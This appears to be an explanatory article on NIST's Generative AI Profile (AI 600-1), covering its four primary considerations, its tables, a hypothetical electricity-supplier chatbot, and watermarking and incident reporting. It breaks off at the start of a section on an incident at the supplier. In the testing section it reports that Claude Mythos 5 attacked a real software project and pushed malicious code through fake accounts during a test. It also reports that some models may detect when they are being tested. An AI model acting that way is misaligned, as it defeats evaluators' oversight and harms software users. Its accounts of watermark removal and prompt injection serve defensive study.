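# The four primary considerations in NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)

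## What are the four primary considerations, and where did they come from?

NIST AI 600-1 is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published it in July 2024. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. The guide shares its main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, with an older NIST document, so it is usually called "the profile", after its subtitle, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*.

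Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, 212 of them, laid out in tables. In the introduction NIST writes that these actions "primarily address" four "primary considerations":

- Governance is the set of policies, roles and oversight arrangements through which an organization manages the risks of its generative AI, including any models or data it gets from other companies.
- Content provenance is information on the origin and history of a piece of content or data, carried by means such as metadata or watermarks.
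- Pre-deployment testing is the work of measuring what a system can do, where it fails and what harm it might cause, before its release.
- Incident disclosure is the recording, reporting and sharing of information about AI incidents, which are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm.

These four set the scope of the document. The tables have a different arrangement, which comes from the older framework.

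### The framework underneath

The older document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write it, and NIST spent 18 months drafting it with feedback from government, industry and civil society. This history comes from *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The AI RMF is voluntary too, and NIST wrote it for organizations of every size and sector.

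The AI RMF groups risk management into four functions. Govern covers building a culture of risk management inside the organization. Map covers working out the context in which a system will operate and identifying the risks that follow from it. Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers ranking them and acting on them. The four functions are divided into numbered categories, and those categories into 72 subcategories in all.

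A subcategory describes an outcome. Under Manage 4.3, for example, an organization tells the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and follows a documented process for tracking and recovering from them. The subcategory does not specify how to achieve this, and the method will differ between a bank's credit model and a chatbot.

NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting, application or technology. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where, as Ee and colleagues describe, NIST and industry built profiles for manufacturing and election infrastructure on top of a general Cybersecurity Framework. The generative AI profile is "cross-sectoral", meaning that it covers a technology many industries use.

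### How the tables work

Before the tables comes a list of twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse. NIST included only risks for which some empirical evidence existed at the time of writing, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The twelve, under NIST's own names, are:

- CBRN Information or Capabilities: easier access to knowledge or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
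- Confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
- Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content: easier production of threatening or inciting material, and recommendations to self-harm or break the law.
- Data Privacy: leakage and unauthorized use of personal or sensitive data.
- Environmental Impacts: damage to ecosystems from the computing power that models consume.
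- Harmful Bias or Homogenization: amplified prejudice, uneven performance across groups or languages, and outputs that become too much alike.
- Human-AI Configuration: people relying on a system too heavily, shunning it without good reason or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
- Information Integrity: cheaper production of content that blurs fact and fiction, up to large disinformation campaigns.
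- Information Security: easier hacking with the help of AI, and new ways to attack the AI systems themselves.
- Intellectual Property: unauthorized copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content: above all synthetic child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of adults.
- Value Chain and Component Integration: third-party data, models and software that nobody has properly vetted or can trace.

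The considerations are kinds of work an organization can do to address the twelve risks. Testing, for instance, is relevant to nearly all of them.

Each table opens with one AI RMF subcategory and lists the suggested actions beneath it. Every action has an ID showing its function and subcategory, and a tag for each risk it is meant to reduce. A few tags are irregular. For example, one action under Govern 1.4 is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the profile's twelve risks. A line at the bottom of the table lists the tasks the subcategory concerns, such as AI deployment or procurement. No column shows which of the four considerations an action serves.

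A count of the tables gives the following coverage.

| Function | Subcategories in the AI RMF | Subcategories in the profile | Suggested actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 15 | 58 |
| Map | 18 | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | 22 | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | 13 | 9 | 43 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 212 |

So the profile covers about two thirds of the AI RMF, and only half of Map.

Action GV-1.5-001 shows how the considerations relate to the tables. GV stands for Govern, 1.5 for the subcategory and 001 for the first action under it. Govern 1.5 is the outcome that an organization plans ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management, with clear roles. The recommended action is to decide who in the organization is responsible for periodically reviewing content provenance and incident monitoring. Its only risk tag is Information Integrity. The action therefore covers governance, provenance and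 incidents, but a reader using the tags to find everything the profile recommends on incidents would miss it.

The same table has two more actions. GV-1.5-002 concerns reviews of how the organization responded to incidents and disclosed them. GV-1.5-003 recommends keeping records of TEVV (test, evaluation, validation and verification, NIST's collective term for checking an AI system) and of the methods used to make the origin of content transparent. Together, the three actions under this single subcategory cover all four considerations.

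NIST also uses the considerations to explain why some subcategories are missing. In footnote 13, NIST says that the document focused on the working group's efforts and the primary considerations, and that it may add the missing subcategories later. This explanation is only roughly right. Manage 1.1, the decision whether a system's development or deployment should go ahead, is absent, although it is hard to think of a subcategory closer to the purpose of pre-deployment testing. (Actions under Govern 1.3 and Measure 4.2 do address go/no-go decisions.) Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, is present with four actions, including estimating a model's energy and water use and checking whether carbon offsets work, though none of the four considerations obviously covers environmental impact. The word "primarily" in the introduction allows for such exceptions, but there are a fair number of them.

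### Where the four came from

NIST gives two slightly inconsistent accounts of where the four considerations came from. Both involve the Generative AI Public Working Group, a body of volunteers that NIST set up in 2023. The profile's introduction describes the group's focus as "limited to" the four considerations, which suggests that they defined the scope of the work. Appendix A, which discusses the four at length, describes them as "derived as overarching themes" from the group's consultation, which suggests that they resulted from the work. The dates help to decide between the two accounts.

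NIST announced the group on 22 June 2023. Anyone interested could sign up until 9 July, and members, who eventually numbered about 2,500, would work together online. The group's short-term goal was to gather input for a profile applying the AI RMF to generative AI. Its medium-term goal was to support NIST's work on testing and measurement, including NIST's part in the AI Village at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. Its long-term goal was to look for ways to use generative AI on problems in health, the environment and climate change. The announcement included testing as a field of NIST's own work, but it did not include the four primary considerations.

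They appear soon afterwards, in a NIST concept note to the working group dated 8 August 2023, 30 days after sign-up closed. The note is known only through two footnotes in an October 2023 report by Ee and colleagues. According to the footnotes, it linked pre-deployment testing to seven AI RMF subcategories and content provenance to three. Neither footnote covers governance or incident disclosure, but this is weak evidence that the note left them out, because Ee and colleagues were matching a list of company promises to AI RMF subcategories and cited the note only for the two promises where it helped.

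The same report has the earliest known mention of all four together. Ee and colleagues write that the working group "is expected to address" governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. They cite a NIST web page retrieved on 9 October 2023.

This evidence better supports "limited to". NIST sent the note to the group, and by early October NIST was presenting the four considerations as the group's task, months before there was a draft to derive them from. The other account could still be partly true. Members might have proposed the themes in the several weeks the group had in July and early August, and NIST could then have written them up, but the consultation would have had to produce all four very quickly.

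The four considerations may also have come from voluntary commitments that seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House in July 2023, less than three weeks before the concept note. According to Ee and colleagues, the commitments included internal and external security testing before release and technical means of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks. These closely resemble pre-deployment testing and content provenance. The companies also promised to share safety information and set up ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, which is at least related to incident disclosure. The link to governance is weaker. Ee and colleagues name internal governance practices, along with monitoring and incident response after release, as areas where the commitments could have gone further. NIST could plausibly have had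 the commitments in mind that summer, but neither the profile nor Ee and colleagues trace the four considerations to them, and the resemblance may only reflect wider discussions in Washington at the time.

Executive Order 14110, by contrast, cannot have been the source of the four themes, because President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, three weeks after Ee and colleagues had found them on NIST's website. The order turned a project already under way into an obligation with a deadline. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. On its web page about this assignment, *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, NIST says that the group's work on a profile "supports fulfilling" the assignment and that it will combine that work with responses to a public request for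 information. According to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, the group's work also contributed to a second assignment under the order, so content provenance ended up with its own report.

One response to NIST's request for information, which ran from December 2023 to February 2024, shows part of the drafting process. In it, Bich Thuy Le commented on a set of tables stamped "draft" that cover nine Govern subcategories, with columns for background, suggested actions and documentation questions. The tables are unattributed, but judging by the wording, the working group or NIST's staff probably wrote them. Under Govern 1.2, the background column lists 24 matters that an organization's existing policies might cover, from accessibility to workforce diversity. The governance part of Appendix A includes 23 of them, some slightly reworded. The final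 tables include all nine subcategories and many of the suggested actions, such as considering users' emotional entanglement with a system before shutting it down.

If the tables came from the group, NIST's second account makes more sense. The governance theme was already taking shape, subcategory by subcategory, before the public draft of April 2024. Much of the background column later became prose in Appendix A, while the actions went into the profile's tables. In that case, the four headings would have been in place before the consultation, and NIST would have derived the content of the considerations from it.

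The order set a deadline of 26 July 2024 for the profile, according to *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a slide presentation by NIST's chief AI advisor. NIST's editorial board approved the text on 25 July. NIST released it the next day, according to *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024), a law firm's summary. In Appendix A, NIST credits nine staff members with leading the working group. Two of them, Reva Schwartz and Martin Stanley, are also among the eight staff members and guest researchers credited for the profile as a whole, so there was some continuity between the group and the final text.

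How much of the August 2023 plan survived the year? All ten subcategories that Ee and colleagues report from the concept note are in the final tables:

| Theme in the concept note | Subcategories | In the final tables |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Govern 2.1; Map 2.3 and 4.1; Measure 1.1, 1.3, 2.3 and 2.7 | 7 of 7 |
| Content provenance | Govern 4.2; Measure 2.9; Manage 3.2 | 3 of 3 |

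All ten of the concept note's subcategories appear in the profile, which is suggestive but not much more. Ten drawn at random from the 72 would all fall among the profile's 49 only about once in 65 tries, but that figure overstates the significance of the match because some subcategories are so central that anyone would pick them. Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, working on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, listed eleven top-priority subcategories, which Ee and colleagues reproduce. Nine of those are also in the profile. The two exceptions are Manage 1.1 and Map 1.5, which the Berkeley researchers used for setting limits on acceptable risk.

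The final actions only partly follow the note's plan. Testing stayed roughly where the note had put it, with actions on red-teaming (structured attempts to draw flaws and harmful outputs from a model) under Measure 1.3 and 2.7, and one on sharing test results under Measure 2.3. Provenance moved, and none of the three actions under Govern 4.2 in the final text mentions it. Under Measure 2.9 it is one item in a long list of model details to document, and under Manage 3.2 it appears in three of the nine actions. A larger group is under Measure 1.1, which the note had assigned to testing, where five of the nine actions concern the origin or authenticity of content.

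## What does the profile advise on governance and on testing before release?

The profile's advice on governance is based on the idea that an organization that already manages the risks of its software, or of older kinds of AI, can adapt most of its controls to generative AI. NIST lists 25 such controls in Appendix A, including audits, staff credentials and secure software development. Most are not specific to generative AI. The clearest exception is the use of tools that detect and label synthetic content.

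Organizations still need to make some adjustments, because they understand the risks and long-term performance of generative AI less well than those of other AI tools, and people react to it in very different ways. One model may write code for engineers, summarize documents for managers and chat with the public. NIST therefore suggests that these systems may need more human review, more documentation and closer attention from management. Organizations may also want to revise their risk tiers, the levels (such as low, medium and high) that determine how much scrutiny a system gets.

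### From risk tier to release decision

Most of the corresponding actions are under Govern 1.3, the subcategory on matching the amount of risk management to an organization's risk tolerance. GV-1.3-001 lists nine factors to consider when setting a risk tier. Several concern harm to people, such as threats to public safety, emotional entanglement with a chatbot, and a heavier impact on some groups than on others. Others are more technical, including new security vulnerabilities, dependence on other IT systems, and performance that varies over time.

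NIST recommends that organizations establish minimum thresholds for performance, or other assurance criteria, and review them as part of the go/no-go decision on a system's release (GV-1.3-002). For highly capable models, it also recommends that developers write a test plan for weapons-related and offensive cyber capabilities before development begins (GV-1.3-003).

The profile recommends a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). Its examples of such risk are significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are already occurring, and large-scale risks that "could occur" (GV-1.3-006). Read literally, the last example could apply to almost any system with millions of users, so an organization would have to decide for itself what triggers the plan.

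The profile sets no thresholds, such as a maximum error rate or a number of successful attacks at which a company should call off a release. This is reasonable for guidance that covers every industry, since an error rate that hardly matters in a tool for drafting slogans could be dangerous in one that summarizes patients' records. But it means two companies can follow GV-1.3-002 faithfully and release systems of very different quality.

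A company can also lower its own threshold when a deadline approaches. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, lists competitive pressure among the barriers to overseeing AI systems already in use. That pressure is probably at least as strong before release. The profile's main safeguard against this is to have organizations record the trade-offs and decision processes behind choices such as a model's release (MG-1.3-001), so a lowered threshold should at least be documented.

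GV-2.1-005 also advises protecting whistleblowers, but only those who report, on reasonable belief, that their organization is breaking the law, has already caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer who learns that a team skipped its safety tests may have good reason to worry but not be covered, because without the tests there may be no data on the danger.

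### Checks on suppliers

Many organizations buy generative AI instead of building it, and 17 of the 58 Govern actions deal with third parties. NIST mostly extends familiar controls here too. Appendix A mentions software bills of materials (lists of the components inside a product), service level agreements and auditors' reports on a supplier. Organizations may also apply different controls to general-purpose models, tools with embedded AI, and fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular task).

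NIST advises buyers to check vendors and their tools against databases of known incidents and vulnerabilities (GV-6.1-009). It recommends contract clauses that let buyers evaluate a supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006) and that settle who is liable for incidents and for later changes to the system (GV-6.2-007). It also advises buyers to reassess the risks if they fine-tune a third-party model or use one for a purpose that the original tests did not cover (MG-3.1-003).

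A buyer may not be able to check much in practice. One action on third-party resources, MG-3.1-004, recommends "reasonable measures" to review training data for weapons information and protected works, but the developer of a proprietary model may well refuse to share that data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed.

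### Why NIST doubts existing tests

TEVV, the checking of AI systems, is meant to start early in a system's life and continue in repeated rounds, with input from people who will build, use or be affected by the system. In Appendix A, NIST presents "pre-deployment testing" partly as a stopgap that organizations may use until more rigorous early methods for generative AI mature.

Existing tests may be inadequate, partly because people judge models by exams meant for humans, such as intelligence tests and professional licensing exams. A high score on a law exam does not guarantee that a model gives reliable legal advice. Jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's safety rules, can reveal that a safeguard fails, but it may not systematically measure how often ordinary answers are wrong.

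Results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, may not carry over from the laboratory to real use. Models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so a model that scores well on carefully written questions may do worse with customers who type in a hurry and leave out details. NIST adds that long-term effects on politics, society and the economy are difficult to estimate with current methods.

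Two months before it published the profile, NIST went even further in its plan for ARIA, a pilot program for evaluating language models. The plan called "ground truth" evaluations, which compare a model's output with known correct answers, irrelevant for measuring the accuracy of such multipurpose models. Yet MP-2.3-001 in the profile recommends this comparison, alongside other methods. The two positions are compatible if the use is narrow enough. A question about a customer's last bill has a correct answer, unlike many of the questions people ask a general-purpose chatbot.

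Several actions under Measure respond to these weaknesses:

- MS-2.5-001 advises against extrapolating a system's capabilities from narrow or anecdotal tests.
- MS-2.13-001 recommends estimating the error in each pre-deployment metric and showing that the metric captures the intended concept. A count of rude words, for example, is a poor measure of hateful content.
- MS-2.3-003 recommends sharing test results with the people who have authority to approve a release.

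### Feedback from users and red teams

NIST also recommends "structured public feedback", which covers three ways of learning how a system behaves when people other than its developers use it.

Participatory engagement means asking people for feedback through focus groups, small user studies or surveys. It is usually the least structured of the three methods and comes early in development, when a company can still change its plans easily. Field testing means observing people using the system in realistic conditions. With enough users, a field test can estimate how likely a problem is. Both methods involve human subjects, so NIST advises organizations to obtain informed consent and compensate participants.

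The remaining method is red-teaming, for which NIST describes four types of team:

- General public: ordinary users, who bring their own experience and may have instructions to follow. This works better with large groups.
- Expert: specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity.
- Combination: experts and members of the public together. Experts might, for instance, check or rewrite the prompts that the public came up with.
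- Human and AI: people working with generative AI, which can cost less than human testers alone and may bring out different kinds of harm.

The quality of a red team's results depends on who is on the team, and NIST recommends a mix of disciplines and backgrounds, as well as knowledge of the setting where people will use the system. It also recommends analyzing the results further before they influence a decision. This is sound advice, because a red team can show that a failure is possible but usually not how common it will be.

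### An illustration: a chatbot for an electricity supplier

The following example and its numbers are imaginary. An electricity supplier licenses a language model from a developer and fine-tunes it on past conversations with customers. The resulting chatbot will answer questions about tariffs and look up bills.

The supplier first assigns the chatbot to one of its three risk tiers, using the factors in GV-1.3-001. The chatbot will be connected to billing records, it might tell customers something false about what they owe, and some messages during an outage will come from people who rely on powered medical equipment. The supplier therefore picks the highest tier, for which its own rules require independent testers and approval by a risk committee.

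The supplier next checks the developer. It reads the model's system card (MG-3.1-005), which is the developer's published account of the model's tests and limitations. It also searches incident databases for the product and negotiates a liability clause.

It then writes a test plan. The testers may not work on the chatbot's development (MS-1.3-003). They compare the model before and after fine-tuning, to make sure that the extra training has not weakened its safety controls (MS-2.7-008). A red team tries prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the model's input to override those of its operator (MS-2.7-007). In a field test, volunteers ask about their bills in their own words. The committee sets the thresholds before any results come in:

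| Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billing questions from the field test | At most 1% wrong answers | 4 wrong answers (0.8%) |
| 200 red-team attempts to get another customer's data | No successes | No successes |
| 100 messages about an emergency | All go to a human | 91 go to a human |

The third result prevents release. The supplier installs a separate filter that sends messages about outages and medical equipment straight to staff. The testers then repeat the test with 100 new messages, and all of them reach a human.

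The other two results are less reassuring than they look. With 4 errors in 500 questions, a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.2% to 2%, so the chatbot may still exceed the 1% threshold. A confidence interval is of little use for the red-team result, because the testers chose their attacks and a real attacker may choose others.

The committee therefore decides on a staged release, an option that NIST mentions under MG-1.3-001. For the first two months only 5% of customers can use the chatbot, and staff check a sample of its answers about bills. If the error rate rises above 1%, the halt plan under GV-1.3-007 takes effect and all customers go back to the telephone line. (Under GV-6.2-006, NIST recommends testing such fallbacks and notes that they may include manual processing.)

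The profile sets out a sequence of decisions but leaves all of them to the supplier. The supplier could have set the error threshold at 5%, released the chatbot to everyone and still followed GV-1.3-002.

NIST has itself built a more limited tool, a chatbot for internal use at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant documents and bases its answers on them. According to NIST's *Development of an Internal-Use NCCoE Chatbot* (2025), the center reissued its report after a month to show more clearly what the chatbot could do that a generic model could not. The electricity supplier might want to make the same comparison before paying for fine-tuning.

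### How the advice on testing has held up

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 largely supports NIST's doubts. In July 2025, a year after publishing the profile, NIST outlined a proposed standard for TEVV and said it did not expect the standard to prescribe methods, because they were still changing so much. Rao and colleagues call pre-deployment evaluations common and valuable but note that even the most rigorous ones do not always predict how a model performs in use. Problems that have emerged after release include false claims, security exploits and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

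Testing is also difficult because some models can detect when they are being tested. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. It found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models detecting the test, according to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

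This affects how much a go/no-go threshold can show. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report, recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it believes it is in a simulation. Good behavior under the same belief is much weaker evidence. A failed test can therefore still justify holding back a release, but a pass is weaker evidence for going ahead than it appears.

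None of the profile's actions directly addresses a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. The closest is MS-4.2-002, in which NIST recommends evaluating systems in real-world scenarios to find problems that controlled tests miss. That advice is still useful, but NIST was concerned with unrealistic tests, and making the users and their questions realistic is not enough if the model can recognize tests.

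NIST has since worked on several of the weaknesses it described in 2024. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and colleagues have produced two documents on benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduces a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. In February, NIST published a statistical method for estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning how well a model would do on the wider class of questions that a benchmark samples. The method also estimates how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

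NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This would help the electricity supplier with its 4 errors in 500, but the objection to exams remains, because a more precise score on a set of science questions still measures only how well a model answers science questions.

Another weakness is that test questions can end up in a model's training data, which inflates its score. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, where volunteers submit models for testing on data that the developers have never seen. The first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the platform is of little immediate use for testing a customer chatbot. But organizations can contribute their own data and a task, and find out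 how leading models perform on it.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, is the draft most relevant to the profile's main criticism of testing, that tests do not fit the setting in which a system is used. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own objectives. Like the profile, it lets the organization choose what to measure. The name refers to athletic contests, because the system goes through a series of "events". Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, recommends the framework to leaders who rely on checklists. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

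### Does testing before release leave a gap?

The four considerations name only pre-deployment testing, which could give the impression that testing ends at release. Incident disclosure, another of the four, matters mainly after something has gone wrong, and none of the four is devoted to routine monitoring of a system that seems to be working.

An organization that works through the profile's tables will see that testing should continue after release. The profile lists seven actions under Manage 4.1, which covers monitoring after deployment. In one of them, MG-4.1-002, NIST recommends processes for this monitoring, particularly for confabulation and for weapons-related and cyber risks. Elsewhere, NIST recommends evaluating capabilities and safeguards both before and after deployment (GV-1.2-002) and doing adversarial testing at regular intervals (MS-4.2-001).

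But the advice is thinner than the advice on testing before release. MG-4.1-002 does not specify how often to check a system or what to measure, and Appendix A has no section on monitoring. Rao and colleagues divide the subject into six categories, which give some idea of what is missing:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service runs consistently
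- human factors: whether people get good outputs and can understand the system
- security: whether it is vulnerable to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and standards
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

The seven actions under Manage 4.1 touch on functionality, security and human factors. None is directly about keeping the service running or effects on society.

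The four considerations do leave a gap, but adding a fifth heading would not have filled it, and NIST may not have been able to offer much more in 2024. Nearly two years later, Rao and colleagues still found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

Bought-in models make monitoring even harder, because each party sees only part of what happens. The electricity supplier can read its customers' conversations but may not know that the developer has changed the model. The developer, as Rao and colleagues point out, may not know how people are using the model unless its own customers share that information. The supplier would be wise to have its contract require notice of every update, and to run the 100 emergency messages again after each one.

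## What does the profile advise on tracing content and on disclosing incidents?

A company that buys a model often knows little about the data behind it. The profile's advice on content provenance partly addresses this problem, but the profile uses the term for two different records and does not always distinguish between them.

In GV-1.2-001, NIST recommends policies for documenting the history of training data and generated content, with some allowance for developers' trade secrets. This history includes where a developer got its training texts and images, who holds rights in them and what has happened to them since, as well as which system generated a picture, when, and who edited it afterwards. In MG-4.1-006, which is mainly about datasets, NIST recommends tracking deletions, correction requests and other changes that could make the origin of content harder to verify. If a photographer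 has her pictures removed from a dataset, for example, the developer should still be able to tell which versions contained them.

MG-2.2-002 mixes up records of training data with records of outputs when it recommends documenting the sources of training data to trace the origin of AI-generated content. A list of sources may help a developer answer a copyright claim, but it will rarely show where a particular output came from, because a model combines patterns from a huge number of documents. Tracing an output usually requires a record made when the system generated it.

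The two histories partly overlap because generated text and images end up on the web, where developers collect training data. NIST warns of "model collapse", in which a model trained on too much synthetic data produces less varied outputs. It recommends checking the share of synthetic data in a training set (MS-2.11-005), which is much easier if generated content is marked.

### How the marks work and how they fail

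Appendix A names the main techniques but hardly explains them. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) gives more detail. The executive order also called for this separate report on provenance, which came out four months after the profile.

Metadata is information that accompanies a file's picture or sound, such as the author, the date and the software used. To sign metadata, the software computes a hash (a short code calculated from the file's contents), adds it to the metadata and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the metadata and whether the file has changed. Unsigned metadata can't be checked this way, and anyone can rewrite it.

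Both kinds of record are easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and NIST describes signed metadata as extra information for those "who manage to receive it". A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a person made the image.

A watermark puts the information into the content. An overt watermark, such as a logo in the corner of a video, needs no special software to read, but people can often crop it out. A covert watermark is a pattern of changes too small for people to notice, which a detector program looks for. A simple version overwrites the least significant bits of certain pixels, the digits that affect their color least. Compressing or cropping the image can destroy this pattern. More durable methods spread the pattern across the whole image, for instance by embedding it in the random noise that many image generators start from.

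Text is harder to watermark because it has fewer places to hide a pattern and small changes can alter the meaning. One method influences the model's choice of each token (a word or piece of a word):

1. The system computes a pseudo-random number from the preceding text.
2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The model chooses its next token with a preference for the green list.
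4. Later, a detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a human writer who doesn't know the lists would use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200. At least 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts, so a count that high is strong evidence that a model wrote the text. But in a reply of 20 tokens, a human writer would reach the same proportion, at least 14 green tokens, about 6% of the time. The method also works poorly on questions with few plausible answers, because the model has little choice of words, and paraphrasing weakens the pattern.

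People who want to remove a watermark usually can. NIST cites research in which an AI system learned to strip watermarks from images without knowing the watermarking scheme. It also cites a mathematical proof that a watermark can always be removed if it keeps the image close to its original pixels. The proof doesn't cover watermarks planted in the random noise from which an image is generated, but researchers have removed those too, given enough access to the detector or enough marked images. This evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer watermarks may be harder to remove. Watermarks are still useful because many people who share an AI image aren't trying to hide its origin, and the more durable watermarks usually survive common edits.

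Watermarks can also be forged. If a developer publishes everything needed to detect its watermark, anyone can check a file, but with some schemes anyone can also add the watermark to a genuine photograph. If the developer keeps the key private instead, the public has to rely on the developer to check files.

Fingerprinting stores a compact code for each of a service's outputs without changing the output. The service can later compare a suspicious file with the stored codes. This can identify only the service's own outputs, and the stored codes may reveal what users have been making. NIST notes that researchers had not yet extensively studied how well matching against stored outputs works or how it affects privacy.

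Other detectors need no mark or stored copy and look for statistical traces of AI generation. Even with low error rates, they can wrongly flag more texts than they correctly flag. If a university received 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, a detector that caught 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 45 essays correctly and about 48 wrongly. In MS-2.7-005, NIST recommends measuring the rates of both kinds of error, again without setting a threshold.

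Even accurate provenance information can mislead people. A genuine photograph with a false caption passes every technical check, and NIST warns that transparency can create a false sense of trust. The profile's action MP-3.4-001 sensibly recommends evaluating whether users correctly understand where content comes from.

### Durability and computing cost

Appendix A.1.6 includes a confusing sentence about watermarks. NIST writes that an organization that prioritizes robustness (durability) "may inadvertently diminish computational complexity", which it defines as the resources required for watermarking. Read literally, this means that more durable watermarks require fewer resources, which would not be a trade-off. NIST almost certainly meant that they require more.

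The later report supports that reading. Overwriting a few bits per pixel is simple, but the resulting watermark is fragile. NIST notes that methods based on an image's frequencies (its balance of coarse and fine detail) may need substantial computing power, and that methods using machine learning are computationally intensive. A service that makes millions of images a day might choose a weaker watermark to reduce computation.

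Durability does not always require more computing, though, and the later report focuses more on two other trade-offs. Suppose an image can hold 1,000 bits of hidden information before people notice a difference. A developer could store a 100-bit record ten times or a 10-bit identifier a hundred times. The identifier would be more likely to survive editing but would carry less information. The developer could also make room for more copies by changing more of the image, but this would visibly distort it.

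### Labeling laws

The profile leaves it to each organization whether to mark its content and how. Some laws now require marking.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format. According to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December. COBALT, another law firm, notes that the European Commission has issued guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

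California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The legislature postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026. India's amended IT rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, require labels on synthetic audio and visual content, along with permanent metadata or a similar identifier where technically feasible.

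The EU law requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible, which may not be very far, given the research on removing watermarks. These laws are likely to work best for content from large commercial services, because someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off.

### What counts as an incident

Provenance can help investigators trace a harmful output to its source. The profile's section on incidents advises organizations on what to do once they learn of the harm.

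NIST defines an AI incident by its consequences. The system must contribute, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

NIST took the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and links to the OECD's page on its methods for tracking incidents. The definition covers harm to a single person as well as harm that appears only in aggregate, such as systemic discrimination. It sets no minimum level of harm, so an incident could range from a chatbot costing one customer a few dollars to one helping cause a citywide blackout.

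In July 2024, NIST wrote that "formal channels do not currently exist" for reporting and documenting AI incidents. That was true of general channels, but some sectors already had their own. MG-4.3-003 mentions two US examples: reports of health data breaches under the privacy law HIPAA and crash reports for autonomous vehicles.

For other incidents, NIST refers organizations to public databases, and it acknowledges that their maintainers decide case by case what to track. Some select incidents by how much media coverage they receive, so their databases probably omit harm that never reaches the news. Of the databases the profile names, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect harmful events, while CVE and the National Vulnerability Database list software weaknesses, whether or not they have harmed anyone. A buyer therefore learns fairly little from finding no entry for a product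 in any of these databases.

### An incident at the electricity supplier

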